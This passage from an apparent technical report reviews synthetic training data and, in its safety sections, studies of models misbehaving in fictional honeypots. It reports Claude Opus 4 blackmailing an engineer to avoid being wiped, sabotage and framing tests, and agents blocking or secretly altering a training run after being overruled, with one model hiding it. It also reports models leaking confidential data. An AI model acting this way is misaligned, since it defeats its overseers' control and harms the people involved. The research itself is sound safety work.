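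The inequality applies only if the generator learned solely from $X$. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) calls a process with no other source "information-closed". It argues that synthetic data can be effective only when the process includes another source correlated with the task, such as a program that checks answers or a fixed set of references. A language model pretrained on much of the web is such a source for a company with 100 messages.

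### The generator's own knowledge

Gan and Liu build their 2024 theory on this reply. In their account, a developer puts a few real examples into a prompt, a generator writes new examples from it, and the developer edits or filters the output. They call the real examples "anchor data", but these correspond to the seed set in FAC Synthesis, not its much larger anchor set.

Let $P$ be the target distribution, $M$ the generator's output distribution and $Q$ the distribution of the finished synthetic data. For a loss of at most $C$, the gap between target loss and training loss is at most

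$$C\,\big(\mathrm{TV}(P, M) + \mathrm{TV}(M, Q)\big) + \text{sampling error}$$

The task divergence, $\mathrm{TV}(P,M)$, depends on how well the generator suits the task, and the generation divergence, $\mathrm{TV}(M,Q)$, depends on the prompt and the filtering. Gan and Liu argue that a strong generator and a strict prompt limit both.

The bound does not fully support this advice. Suppose 1% of a general-purpose generator's output is customer-service messages, distributed exactly as in the target. The task divergence is then 0.99. A perfect prompt makes the generator write only those messages, so the synthetic data match the target exactly and $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$ is zero. But the prompt has moved the output far from $M$, so the generation divergence is also 0.99, and the two terms add up to 1.98. Defining $M$ as the output after prompting avoids this problem, but filtering out bad examples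 would still increase the generation divergence.

Gan and Liu then define the information gain, which is the part of the output that the prompt does not determine:

$$\Delta I = H(M(p)) - I(h(e_p);\, M(p))$$

$M(p)$ is the generator's output, $H$ is entropy, and $h(e_p)$ is the prompt's contribution to the output. The theory takes its name from the information bottleneck, an account of neural networks in which each step from input to output can only lose information about the input. Synthetic generation reverses the bottleneck because the output can contain information that wasn't in the prompt. A generator prompted with three refund requests might write a fourth about a damaged parcel, a topic from its pretraining data.

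However, $\Delta I$ counts noise as well as knowledge. If the generator adds a random 20-digit order number to each message, the information gain per message rises by 46 nats ($20 \ln 10$), but the model learns nothing about refunds. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* states that randomness adds no information about the task unless it is tied to something that does.

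The theory's bound on sampling error has a related weakness. It limits how much the trained parameters $\theta$ can reveal about the synthetic data $S$:

$$I(S;\theta) \le -\Delta I + H(e_M) + B + \delta$$

$H(e_M)$ is the entropy of the generator's contribution, $B$ measures how much of both contributions the parameters retain, and $\delta$ covers the effects of prompting and filtering. Gan and Liu conclude that a larger information gain improves generalisation. But once the prompt's contribution is known, the remaining uncertainty comes only from the generator, so $\Delta I$ cannot exceed $H(e_M)$. The sum of the first two terms is therefore never negative, and a generator that contributes more tends to increase both $\Delta I$ and $H(e_M)$. The bound is consistent with the generator adding information, but it doesn't show that this information reduces the error.

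### A simulation and a small trial

Gan and Liu illustrate the theory with points in a plane. The target is four Gaussian clusters. The real examples are 50 points from each of two clusters, so the other two are missing. The generator has all four clusters plus two irrelevant ones. They fit one model to the real points and another to points sampled from the generator, and compare each with the target by KL divergence.

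Some synthetic points fall in the two clusters missing from the real examples. The advantage of synthetic data grew when Gan and Liu increased the number of missing clusters, and shrank when they increased the number of clusters in the real examples or the number of irrelevant clusters in the generator.

The result depends on the generator containing the missing clusters, which it does because Gan and Liu put exact copies of them there. The generator also samples without a prompt, so the simulation does not test whether a few examples can direct a generator towards what is missing. A real generator may have learned a missing topic well, badly or not at all. *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies* (2026) deals with languages that have little written text. The generator's vocabulary in these languages is too limited, so the paper supplies it with word lists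 compiled by people and a few human-written sentences.

In an appendix, Gan and Liu report a small trial with real text. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a model from 2019, on instructions and answers that GPT-4o wrote from prompts containing 3, 10 or 20 real examples. Another language model rated the results from 1 to 10. The published scores have passed through a softmax function, which makes them add up to 1. They were 0.141 without fine-tuning, 0.186 to 0.202 with synthetic data and 0.275 with real data. If the softmax was applied to the raw ratings, real data raised the rating by 0.67 points and the best synthetic data raised it by 0.36, about half as much.

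The choice of generator mattered in this trial too. Llama 3.2 3B generated near-identical requests to explain blockchain, artificial intelligence and climate change "in simple terms", and its output was too poor to use for fine-tuning. Yet that output had higher semantic entropy than GPT-4o's (2.94 against 1.07), which again suggests that entropy is a poor guide to useful content.

In FAC Synthesis, the generator is often the same model that will be trained on the data, so it can't add knowledge that the model lacks. The new information comes from the anchor set, the written guideline and the labels. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which applies a similar method to safety data, describes its purpose as reinforcing concepts the model has already learned but does not yet apply reliably. This fits the weak results of FAC Synthesis on programming.

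### The missing long tail

A generator may know about a subject but write about it less often, or in fewer ways, than people do. In *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models on 50 billion tokens of human text, synthetic text or a mixture of the two. The human text came from Dolma, a corpus of web pages, papers, code and books. The synthetic text came from Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks, articles and stories written by Mixtral 8x7B Instruct.

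The table gives the perplexity of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on human text from several sources. Lower is better.

| Test text | Human text only | Mixture with the most synthetic text | Synthetic text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 24.3 | 30.7 | 46.1 |
| Scientific papers (ArXiv) | 22.3 | 24.4 | 35.6 |
| Code (GitHub) | 4.2 | 5.3 | 12.0 |
| European Parliament proceedings | 30.7 | 56.3 | 129.8 |

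To look for a cause, the team measured the perplexity of the training texts under Llama 3 8B. Human texts had perplexities from 1 to over 100, with a long tail of improbable texts. Most synthetic texts scored below 14, within the lowest quarter of the human range. The synthetic text also repeated certain two-word sequences more often. Selecting the synthetic texts that most resembled human text did not help.

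Some of this difference may come from the genre rather than the generator. Textbooks and stories would differ from a corpus with code and web pages even if people had written them. Language may also contribute, since the proceedings are in many languages and Cosmopedia is mostly English. Low perplexity also does not show that a subject is missing, because a clear article about a rare disease can have a lower perplexity than a garbled web page about football.

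Later studies mostly agree that generated text has a narrower vocabulary. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) is closer to this report's setting because it compared human and synthetic fine-tuning data. Human data scored 89.2 for diversity and synthetic data 79.6, and the size of the generator made no significant difference. As the datasets grew, new words kept appearing much faster in the human text. However, the two were almost equally diverse in meaning (0.971 and 0.951).

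Synthetic data with a narrow vocabulary can harm the model trained on it. *Lessons learned from generation of toxic texts with LLMs* (2025) trained models to rewrite toxic messages politely. Every model trained on synthetic messages did worse than the one trained on human data, and the paper attributes this mainly to a lack of variety in the synthetic insults. One generator, Qwen3 32B, used a single swear word over 15,000 times, more than twice as often as the most common term in the human data. The synthetic messages in this study replaced the human ones, whereas FAC Synthesis adds synthetic data to an existing set.

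*How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) reports that generated text still appears to follow Zipf's law, in which a few words are very common and most are rare, so the tail of rare words is shorter but not absent. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) found several rare constructions, such as the one-word sentence "But!", more than ten times in generated news and at most once in a *New York Times* sample of similar size. The difference could be chance, as the paper says, but it suggests that generators may overuse some rare forms while underusing others. The models also differed little from each other, so combining several generators may add less variety than a developer expects.

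The risk grows when models train on the output of earlier models. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists synthetic data as a way to fill the tail and warns that repeated training on generated text erases it. In a simple linear model with $d$ inputs, $T$ examples and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the error after $n$ rounds is

$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1} \times n$$

With 100 inputs, 1,000 examples and a noise variance of 1, the error is 0.11 after one round and 1.11 after ten.

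Zhu, Cheng and colleagues propose editing human text instead of generating new text. A language model reads each document once, and where it gives a token a probability of at least 0.99, the method draws a replacement from the model's eight most probable tokens. Unusual words stay as they are. With these edits, the error in the linear model never exceeds twice its first-round value, or 0.22 in the example.

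The edits raised average scores after supervised fine-tuning by only 0.25 to 0.47 points. Gains this small are unsurprising if the method samples with the model's own probabilities, because a token with a probability of 0.99 is then replaced by itself 99% of the time. In the team's biomedical corpus, 27% of tokens had a probability above 0.9, so fewer than 0.3% of all tokens would change, which is largely why the method avoids most of the distortion.

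### Reasonable examples that form a bad dataset

Synthetic data can also contain too much of a behavior. In an informal research update (2026), Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes training Gemini 3 Flash to have certain traits, including asking for clarification when a request is unclear. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote scenarios in which each trait mattered and answers that showed it. After training, the model asked for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?".

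Each example was reasonable by itself, because the request was unclear and asking was the right response. But if a dataset contains only unclear requests, "ask when the request is unclear" and "always ask" fit it equally well, so the loss cannot distinguish them. Minder and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the models that represented "cakes" all the time. Feature coverage does not measure frequency, so it would not reveal the problem, and neither would a filter that checks one example at a time.

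The team therefore built a procedure that examines the dataset as a whole:

1. **Scan.** A language model reads several batches of conversations and lists the patterns that recur in each batch, whether in structure, rhetoric or behaviour.
2. **Cluster.** The procedure merges duplicates and keeps the patterns that turned up in more than one scan.
3. **Autorate.** Each remaining pattern becomes an instruction for a model that counts it in a larger sample, once by a loose standard and once by a strict one.

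The procedure works on documents as well as chats. In generated stories about Gemini, it revealed a common plot in which a character criticises the model and then suddenly realises the model was right. The team added this plot to a list of patterns for the generator to avoid. The procedure only counts how often patterns occur, so a developer still has to decide which are too frequent, perhaps by running the same count on ordinary conversations.

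The team used the procedure after Gemini had a disappointing result on a test in which it plays a therapist and another model plays a client who tries to get it to confirm a delusion. The scan showed that many training answers opened by validating the user's feelings, which seemed a likely cause. The team removed these examples and retrained the model. In a separate run, they removed answers whose first sentence directly agreed with or rejected the user's premise. Each pattern had appeared in more than 20% of the data.

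| Pattern removed from the training data | Frequency in the model's answers before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict in the first sentence | 52% | 41% |
| Opening that validates the user's feelings | 26% | 20% |

The delusion score barely differed among the three models trained on synthetic data, and all three did much better than a model trained without it. This counts against the suspected cause, but not decisively. Removing every example the detector found reduced validating openings by less than a quarter, so the test compared a model that often validates feelings with one that does so slightly less often. The clearer result is that the model picked up habits from the data that did not show in its test score.

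### Why ordinary chat data helped

Mixing the synthetic examples with ordinary fine-tuning data made these failures less likely than training on synthetic data alone after the model had finished its regular training. The team gives no figures for this comparison.

Ordinary conversations contain the cases that the synthetic examples leave out. Suppose 80% of the mixture consists of clear questions with direct answers. A model that always asks for clarification might give the first token of each direct answer a probability of 0.01, for a loss of 4.61 on that token. Training on the mixture therefore favours asking only when a request is unclear, whereas training on the synthetic examples alone would not penalise always asking.

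The ordinary data also protect skills unrelated to the new traits. The synthetic conversations included no tool calls, and some models trained on them became worse at using tools. This can also distort a safety test, because a model that cannot operate a tool may invent a reason for not using it, and the answer looks like a principled refusal.

### When augmentation can help

*Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions for adding synthetic data to a training set. The source of the synthetic data must contain information about the target that the existing data lack, and the developer must have some real data from the target to test the result. The paper's examples come mainly from medicine and image generation, but the conditions apply more broadly.

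A generator trained only on the existing data fails the first condition. If the data come from a hospital with few elderly patients, the generator will reproduce the imbalance or make it worse. Experiments with such generators have found at most modest gains over repeating the rare examples. A successful case used a generator trained on a large outside collection of medical images, including unlabelled images from the hospitals where the model would be used.

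The second condition is awkward because developers often turn to synthetic data when they have no data from the target. Testing on the original data does not help if the target differs from it. Kulynych and colleagues point out that testing needs far fewer examples than training, so a developer with a few hundred real examples can check whether the addition worked. With 400 examples and an error rate of 20%, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. That is small enough to detect a large improvement, but not the gains of a point or less that many methods in this field produce.

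### A gap that the data can correct

Even with a good source and a test set, better data may not improve a model's final performance. *Advancement or Acceleration?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two benefits of choosing training data carefully: advancement, which improves the best performance a model can reach, and acceleration, which only gets it to the same performance sooner. The paper proves that advancement requires a gap between the training distribution and the target. Without one, ordinary training already minimises the target loss, so no choice of data can lower it further.

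They tested this by selecting 60% of a 5-billion-token pool from OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, and training a 1.1-billion-parameter model on the selection. In one setting, the target was more text from OpenWebMath, so there was almost no gap between the pool and the target. In the other, the target was a mixture of MetaMath and Mammoth, two sets of maths problems with solutions. RHO-1 and BLADE select data using a sample of the target. The table shows average accuracy on eight benchmarks, in percent.

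| Training data | Target: OpenWebMath | Target: MetaMath and Mammoth |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 17.2 | 17.2 |
| Random 60% | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| RHO-1 | 14.5 | 27.1 |
| BLADE | 17.5 | 31.3 |

Three methods that ignore the target scored between 14.3 and 14.9 in both settings. Only selection aimed at a different target produced a large gain.

However, both settings used the same benchmarks, including GSM8K and MATH, whose training problems are the basis of MetaMath. Part of the gain therefore comes from targeting text that resembles the tests. With BLADE, accuracy rose from 4.3% to 21.2% on GSM8K, but only from 20.4% to 20.8% on a test of science knowledge. The loss on held-out target text avoids this problem, and it supports the main claim. BLADE reduced this loss from 1.14 to 0.45 when there was a gap, but did not improve on the whole pool when there was none (1.73 against 1.70).

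Wang and colleagues also propose a way to look for a gap before spending effort on the data. They take a model trained in the ordinary way, subtract its loss on the training data from its loss on the target, and then subtract the same difference for a reference model, to correct for one text being harder than another. The size of the result is $\Delta$:

$$\Delta = \big|(L_{\text{target}} - L_{\text{train}}) - (L^{\text{ref}}_{\text{target}} - L^{\text{ref}}_{\text{train}})\big|$$

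The published losses allow a rough check of $\Delta$. On the MetaMath and Mammoth target, the trained model's loss was 1.14 and the reference model's was 1.26. On held-out OpenWebMath text, which can stand in for the training data, the losses were 1.70 and 1.97. This gives $|(1.14 - 1.70) - (1.26 - 1.97)| = 0.15$, close to the 0.158 measured halfway through training. With OpenWebMath as the target, $\Delta$ was 0.016. As the target shifted from OpenWebMath to MetaMath and Mammoth, $\Delta$ rose steadily, and BLADE's gain over the whole pool rose from 0.3 to 14.1 points.

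There can be a gap even when $\Delta$ is small, because differences can cancel out in an average. For example, a customer-service model might do worse than expected on refunds and better than expected on passwords, and its average loss on the target would look normal. Even when $\Delta$ is large, the model improves only if the available data can correct the gap. Wang and colleagues only select and mix existing text, so they can correct a gap only if their pool contains text closer to the target. A generator that has learned the topic can write what the pool lacks, but adding too many of these examples widens the gap again, as in the four-topic example.

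## Safety training that leaves situations out

For safety training, the target distribution is every situation in which a model could do harm. No developer can collect examples of them all, so a safe model also has to behave well in situations its training left out. In 2025 Anthropic published tests set in fictional scenarios, in which models from many developers, including its own Claude models, behaved badly. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the Claude 4 models failed these tests and which additional training data would have helped.

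### The blackmail test

In the best-known test, the model handles email for a fictional company and is instructed to serve American interests. The emails show that the company is about to wipe the model, and that Kyle, the employee in charge of the wipe, is having an affair. The model can threaten to expose him unless he cancels the wipe. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the same work, reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs.

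Researchers call a test like this a honeypot because it tempts the model to misbehave. Most experiments on conversational data used Claude Sonnet 4 and averaged results over three honeypots: blackmail, sabotage of research, and framing someone for a crime. The model's misalignment rate, the share of runs in which it took the harmful action, was 22%. It could not have learned about the tests in pretraining, which took place before Anthropic published them.

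### Three possible causes

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations:

1. The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless accidentally rewarded this behaviour.
2. The behaviour was a side effect of other training, such as training for capabilities.
3. Safety training left out situations like these, and in them the model fell back on what pretraining had led it to expect of an AI.

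They now think the third is largely responsible. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, the vast majority of its safety data was ordinary chats in which the model did not use tools such as email.

Post-training directly changes the probability of responses to the prompts it contains. It affects responses to other prompts only through the parameters and features they share with the training prompts. Where they share little, the model falls back on behaviour close to what it had after pretraining. For example, a prompt that mentions a planned shutdown and a secret affair resembles the opening of a thriller, and in much science fiction the AI would use the secret to stop the shutdown.

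In a version of the sabotage test about cancer research, Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the scenario gave the AI a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude". This suggests that safety training had partly attached good behaviour to the character called Claude. Sonnet 4 still misbehaved quite often under the name "Claude", so the name explains only part of the misbehaviour. An unfamiliar name might also have raised the rate by making the scenario look more like fiction.

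Anthropic also tracked the misalignment rate while running a reduced version of its post-training, focused on safety data, on a smaller model. The rate fell slightly and levelled off early. If the safety rewards had encouraged blackmail, it should have risen. Using stories about well-behaved AIs to change the model's expectations before fine-tuning also lowered the rate, even though the later training stayed the same.

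These results are stronger evidence against the first explanation than against the second. The reduced run focused on safety data, and a separate reinforcement-learning experiment used only harmlessness environments. Neither included large-scale reinforcement learning on capabilities, which is the cause in the second explanation. A remedy's success is also weak evidence about the cause, because enough good examples could suppress blackmail wherever it came from.

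### What would count against the diagnosis

A direct test would measure how often the pretrained model resorts to blackmail after only basic chat training, and again after each later stage. The third explanation would lose support if blackmail were rare at first and became common after training on, say, programming tasks. It would also lose support if removing one group of reinforcement-learning environments from a full training run made the behaviour disappear. Kutasov and colleagues describe such removals as a normal way to investigate a problem, but report none for blackmail.

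*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarises an earlier Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which models became broadly misaligned in connection with reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly). Ordinary safety training then made the models behave well on chat-like prompts, but they remained misaligned on tasks where they acted as agents. The safety training had the same gap, but the misalignment that remained was connected with reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

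If the behaviour does come from pretraining, it could come from the many stories about people who blackmail their employers rather than from stories about AI. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories with only human characters, 100 of which showed a helpful adviser who starts giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The fine-tuned model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. An assistant can therefore pick up behaviour from human characters, and the Claude experiments do not distinguish this source from science fiction.

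### Training on scenarios close to the test

Kutasov and colleagues tried adding the missing situations to the training data. They had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI agent has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a competing AI. They then sampled responses from the model and used another language model to remove those in which the agent acted unethically. Training on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts, or 30 million tokens, reduced the misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%. Selecting responses with the preference model that scores responses in Anthropic's ordinary training worked even less well.

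The researchers then changed the responses by adding an instruction to the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) while generating them, and deleting it before training. The best instruction told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, act openly within established rules, and argue against unjust rules while leaving the final decision to humans. Training on the resulting responses reduced the rate to about 3%.

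In both datasets, the AI declines to misbehave. In a published example without the added instruction, an AI at a boat-repair yard considers sabotaging a rival system and rejects the idea with a brief explanation that sabotage would compromise its integrity. In an example with the instruction, an AI in a different scenario explains that changing performance data would falsify records, that it must work openly, and that it should object to the unfair measure through proper channels. This reasoning is part of the visible response, and the team had turned off the model's separate reasoning mode in all these datasets.

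| Data added to Claude Sonnet 4's training | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, harmful responses removed | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, responses with ethical reasoning | About 29 million | About 3% |
| The same, larger set | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The number of examples does not explain the improvement, because a partial repeat with 8,000 transcripts in each dataset gave similar results. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. But the added instruction also specifies which values to reason from, and these include honesty and deference to humans, which the honeypots test. Comparing these responses with ones that reason at equal length about practical matters would show whether the values or the deliberation caused the improvement.

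Another drawback of training on test-like scenarios is that it can reduce misbehaviour on the test without making the model safer elsewhere. It did not improve results on a separate automated assessment of the model's behaviour. Anthropic used these scenarios to train two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on the scenarios. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5's score is weak evidence of how it behaves in new situations, because it was trained on scenarios like those in the test.

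### Advice to people with dilemmas

The most efficient dataset contains no agents and no tools. In each conversation, a user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and asks the assistant for advice. The user faces the dilemma, whereas in the honeypots the AI does. The responses follow Claude's constitution, a document in which Anthropic describes the values and character it wants the model to have. The team generated the data in six steps:

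1. They divided the constitution into sections.
2. For each section, the pipeline produced situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem and the stakes are fairly high.
3. Claude Sonnet 4 drafted a prompt for each situation.
4. It reviewed the prompt and rewrote it, for example to make the user sound more like a real person.
5. It answered the prompt under an added instruction to follow the constitution.
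6. It reread the whole conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution, and rewrote the answer to match that section as closely as possible.

In the published example, a security architect for a power grid worries about fast automated attacks. Staff must approve any defensive action that affects more than 10% of the network, and he asks whether to raise this limit to 20% or 25%. The assistant declines to choose a number, because people who know the grid should make that decision. It suggests letting the system take small, reversible measures immediately and requiring human approval for anything that could seriously disrupt the supply.

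Three million tokens of such conversations reduced the misalignment rate as much as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. If the published example is typical in length, three million tokens is only two or three thousand conversations. The model trained on the conversations also did best in the main "misaligned behaviour" category of the separate assessment, but Kutasov and colleagues show this result only in a chart and used an older version of the assessment.

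They then left out individual steps. Without step 4, the rate was 2%, which is within the margin of error. Without step 6, it was 19%, only three points below the rate with no added data. The prompts were the same with or without the final rewrite of the answers, so nearly all the benefit came from the answers.

The answers before that rewrite were probably close to what Sonnet 4 would have said anyway, so training on them would have changed it little. The self-distillation methods described earlier rewrite answers to bring them closer to the model's own outputs. This rewrite may do the opposite, by moving the answers away from the model's usual advice and towards the constitution. The experiment does not show which change mattered, because a rewrite can alter an answer's length, quality and tone as well as its values.

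### Tools that the model never uses

Kutasov and colleagues also changed the safety environments used in reinforcement learning. Each environment consists of a prompt and a way to score the response. The original environments covered many topics, but most contained a harmful request or an attempt to defeat the model's safeguards, with a short system prompt or none.

The team added tool definitions, which describe functions the model can call, such as one that sends an email. They also added a longer and more varied system prompt, which might describe circumstances that supposedly make the harmful request acceptable. The user's message stayed the same. The tools were never useful for the request, and a human user was always present, so the new environments were still quite unlike the honeypots.

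The researchers trained the base model of Sonnet 4, after initial fine-tuning, on several mixtures of old and new environments. Honeypot scores improved faster when the mixture included the new environments, though this does not necessarily mean that the final rate of misalignment was lower. In their introduction, the researchers say that this training "substantially reduced" misalignment, but in the detailed section they call the improvement "small but significant" and give rates only in a chart.

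This is the most direct test of the idea that safety training lacked tool use, because the harmful requests stayed the same while the context around them changed. If a model has learned to refuse only in plain chats, a list of tools may make the situation unfamiliar. Training with unused tools would teach it to respond the same way whether or not tools are listed. However, the team changed the tools and the system prompts together, so the improvement could come from either.

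### What the advice could share with the honeypots

The test-like scenarios resemble the honeypots in format, topic and situation. Both a prompt-based measure of coverage and the distance in the formal bound would rank them well above the advice data. Yet training on them with ordinary responses left a misalignment rate of 15%, compared with about 1% for the advice data. Resemblance to the test therefore cannot explain the gain from the advice data, and if coverage does, the relevant features must be more abstract than format, topic or situation.

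The advice data may have helped partly because their dilemmas let someone reach a legitimate goal by breaking a rule. That structure cannot be sufficient, because the data already had it before the final rewrite, when they barely helped. Another possible reason is the habit of comparing options against values before acting. In a published response from the blackmail test, a model trained on the advice considers five options, rejects both blackmail and telling the company's leaders about the affair, and decides to accept the shutdown. In the published excerpt from the model without this training, the model also mentions ethics but puts its assigned goal first.

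A third possibility is that lessons about the assistant's character carry over from the advice data even though the situation is different. *Story Imprinting* found that an assistant adopts behaviour more often from characters who resemble it, such as helpful rather than dismissive ones, and the speaker in the advice data is the assistant itself.

The advice data were also less independent of the test than their format suggests. The prompt pipeline began with a summary of the behaviour that worried the team, a willingness to take extreme action to advance the model's own interests. Claude then derived relevant principles from the constitution. The conversations are about oversight and breaking rules because the team aimed them at this failure, so the results do not show that advice on arbitrary ethical questions would work as well.

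After a dataset has worked, researchers can always name some feature that it shares with the test. A stricter approach would be to use a sparse autoencoder to list the features active in the honeypots, and predict which of them matter before any training. Researchers could then remove the conversations that activate those features and see whether the misalignment rate rises. Kutasov and colleagues did not try this, and they acknowledge that they cannot fully explain why several of their methods work.

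### Tests on other models

Anthropic ran these experiments on its own models, with its own training data and mostly its own tests. Kutasov and colleagues warn that other developers might get different results. No outside study has repeated the whole comparison, but several have tested parts of it.

Models other than Claude also show a gap between chat and tool use. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) found more violations when models had tools, even on prompts they refused in plain text. *Mind the GAP* (2026) suggests that writing text and choosing tool calls are partly separate processes, so training one does not fully carry over to the other. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compared internal activations in five models. In three, the tool setting seemed to suppress the safety representation that the model uses in chat. Chat training would reach a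 suppressed representation more easily than it would reach a separate process.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, tested directly whether refusals learned without tools carry over to tool use. They fine-tuned seven open models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with answers, none involving tools. They then gave the models new harmful requests and a tool for fetching a web page. Three models called the tool less often on harmful requests, with drops of 20, 55 and 62 percentage points that took their rates from between 70% and 90% to between roughly 28% and 51%. These three still used the tool on at least 94% of harmless requests.

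The other four models became less willing or able to use the tool at all, so their results provide little evidence about safety. Nawal and colleagues ran each model only once, but the three successes show that data without tool calls can sometimes make tool use safer. Before this training, a third of the harmful calls came with a written refusal in the same response.

Training on examples of tool use without any safety content can make a model less safe. Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on about 1,000 records of an agent calling tools, then ran tests from Anthropic's original suite. The table shows how often the model leaked confidential information.

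| Fine-tuning data | Leaking rate |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| ToolACE, a public tool-use dataset | 7.3% |
| Harmless records written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| Harmless records written by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% |
| Harmful records with the harmful actions removed | 24.6% |
| Harmful records | 24.9% |

Filling the gap with tool use alone therefore did not protect the model. Removing the harmful actions made no real difference, much as removing harmful responses from the test-like scenarios did little for Sonnet 4. Both filters screened only for what the agent did, so they left in whatever else in the record shaped the model's behaviour. Dixit's rates come from a single prompt. The records also contain no written reasoning, so they cannot show whether adding reasons would have helped.

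The closest outside test of the advice data is *Constitutional adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026), though it is only partly independent because its first author worked in Anthropic's fellowship programme. Lowet and Kurzeja used a similar pipeline to generate about 18,000 documents, a mixture of advice conversations and stories about AI. They generated a second set in almost the same way, but from a handbook about careful work instead of the constitution. They used each set to train small LoRA adapters, and a related kind of add-on that changes activations, for open models with up to 8 billion parameters.

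The constitution-based add-ons almost eliminated leaking in Anthropic's tests for Qwen3.5 4B, the main model in the study. They also made the model more resistant to attempts to bypass its safeguards, while the handbook-based add-ons made it less resistant. The two sets have the same formats, so the difference must come from the values in the text. Lowet and Kurzeja do not separate the effects of the advice from those of the stories. Their strongest version, which subtracts the handbook's effect from the constitution's, also refused 10 to 18 percentage points more harmless requests and did somewhat worse at coding and tool use.

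Evidence is mixed on whether reasons work better than rules. In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026), rewarding moral reasoning produced the most ethical behaviour across the models tested, but all of them already behaved well when not attacked, and the differences were small.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports contrary evidence. The study gave gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, character training that included reinforcement learning on a constitution. After that stage, the share of subtly misaligned answers had risen from 1.0% to 32.5% with bare rules and to 40.5% with rules grounded in values, so grounding the rules in values did not lower the rate. Some of these answers were flagged as politically sensitive, and the study found no severe misalignment on this test. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their own methods to prevent reward hacking in environments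 that encourage it.

### New scenarios for later models

The original honeypots are becoming less useful for settling these questions, because a perfect score may now reflect familiarity with the test as much as a good training method. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) ran the blackmail scenario and a corporate-espionage scenario on four current models from different developers. None took the harmful action, which the paper attributes to how long the scenarios have been public.

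Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for new failures in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. In one scenario, an agent at an AI company has objected to a training run on ethical grounds, and the project lead has overruled it. Claude Opus 4.5 blocked or altered the run without permission in 8 of 20 attempts, Opus 4.6 in 13 and Opus 4.8 in 5. The Claude models told the team each time, but Gemini 3.1 Pro hid its interference in 11 of 20 attempts. Lynch and colleagues developed the scenario partly by trying versions on Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the rates can't be used to rank the models.

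Anthropic had used its improved safety training on these Claude models, all of which came after the first model to get a perfect score on the blackmail test. Their openness is consistent with the training on advice data, but their refusal to accept the decision is not. A model that has learned to reason about ethics can also use that reasoning to justify an unauthorised action, though this study did not test whether the added data made that more or less likely.

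## Pretraining-style documents as an addition to alignment training

The safety data described so far consist of conversations and records of agents at work. A developer can also train the model on articles, reports and stories that describe good behaviour. Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) aims to change what a model knows or expects by training it on pretraining-style documents written by a language model. Some teams have sharply reduced blackmail and similar behaviour this way. Others found that the effect barely carried over to realistic tests, or that a small amount of contrary data reversed it.

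Despite its name, SDF usually comes before supervised fine-tuning. Kutasov and colleagues train a pretrained model on the documents, then fine-tune it on a small set of general chat transcripts. The transcripts get the model used to conversation and are not meant to teach any particular behaviour. Other researchers call the document stage alignment midtraining, because it comes at the same point as midtraining on code or mathematics.

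### How the documents are generated

Anthropic's main collection is about Claude's constitution. The team wanted text that could have appeared in the pretraining data of a model that already behaves as the constitution describes. The pipeline has five steps:

1. Claude lists about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts.
2. It divides each type into subtypes, which gives several thousand in all.
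3. For each subtype, it drafts several documents in one session, with the constitution in the prompt.
4. A new instance of Claude reviews each draft and rewrites it.
5. The team scores the documents for consistency with the constitution and keeps the best.

The branching is meant to make the documents more varied. The instructions also ask for some neutral or critical documents and forbid common surnames, which would otherwise keep recurring. They forbid invented facts about the outside world because the model would learn those too.

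The team tried several kinds of document, including some that stated that Claude follows the constitution. Text that imitated ordinary web material worked best for teaching the content and for reducing misbehaviour. Open-ended discussion, like a student's report on a national constitution, also taught the content well.

### Documents compared with conversations

To test whether format matters, Kutasov and colleagues turned each set of documents into chats. Claude wrote a question for each document, and a lightly rephrased version of the document became the answer. The team trained separate models on the documents and the chats, then tested what the models had learned about the constitution.

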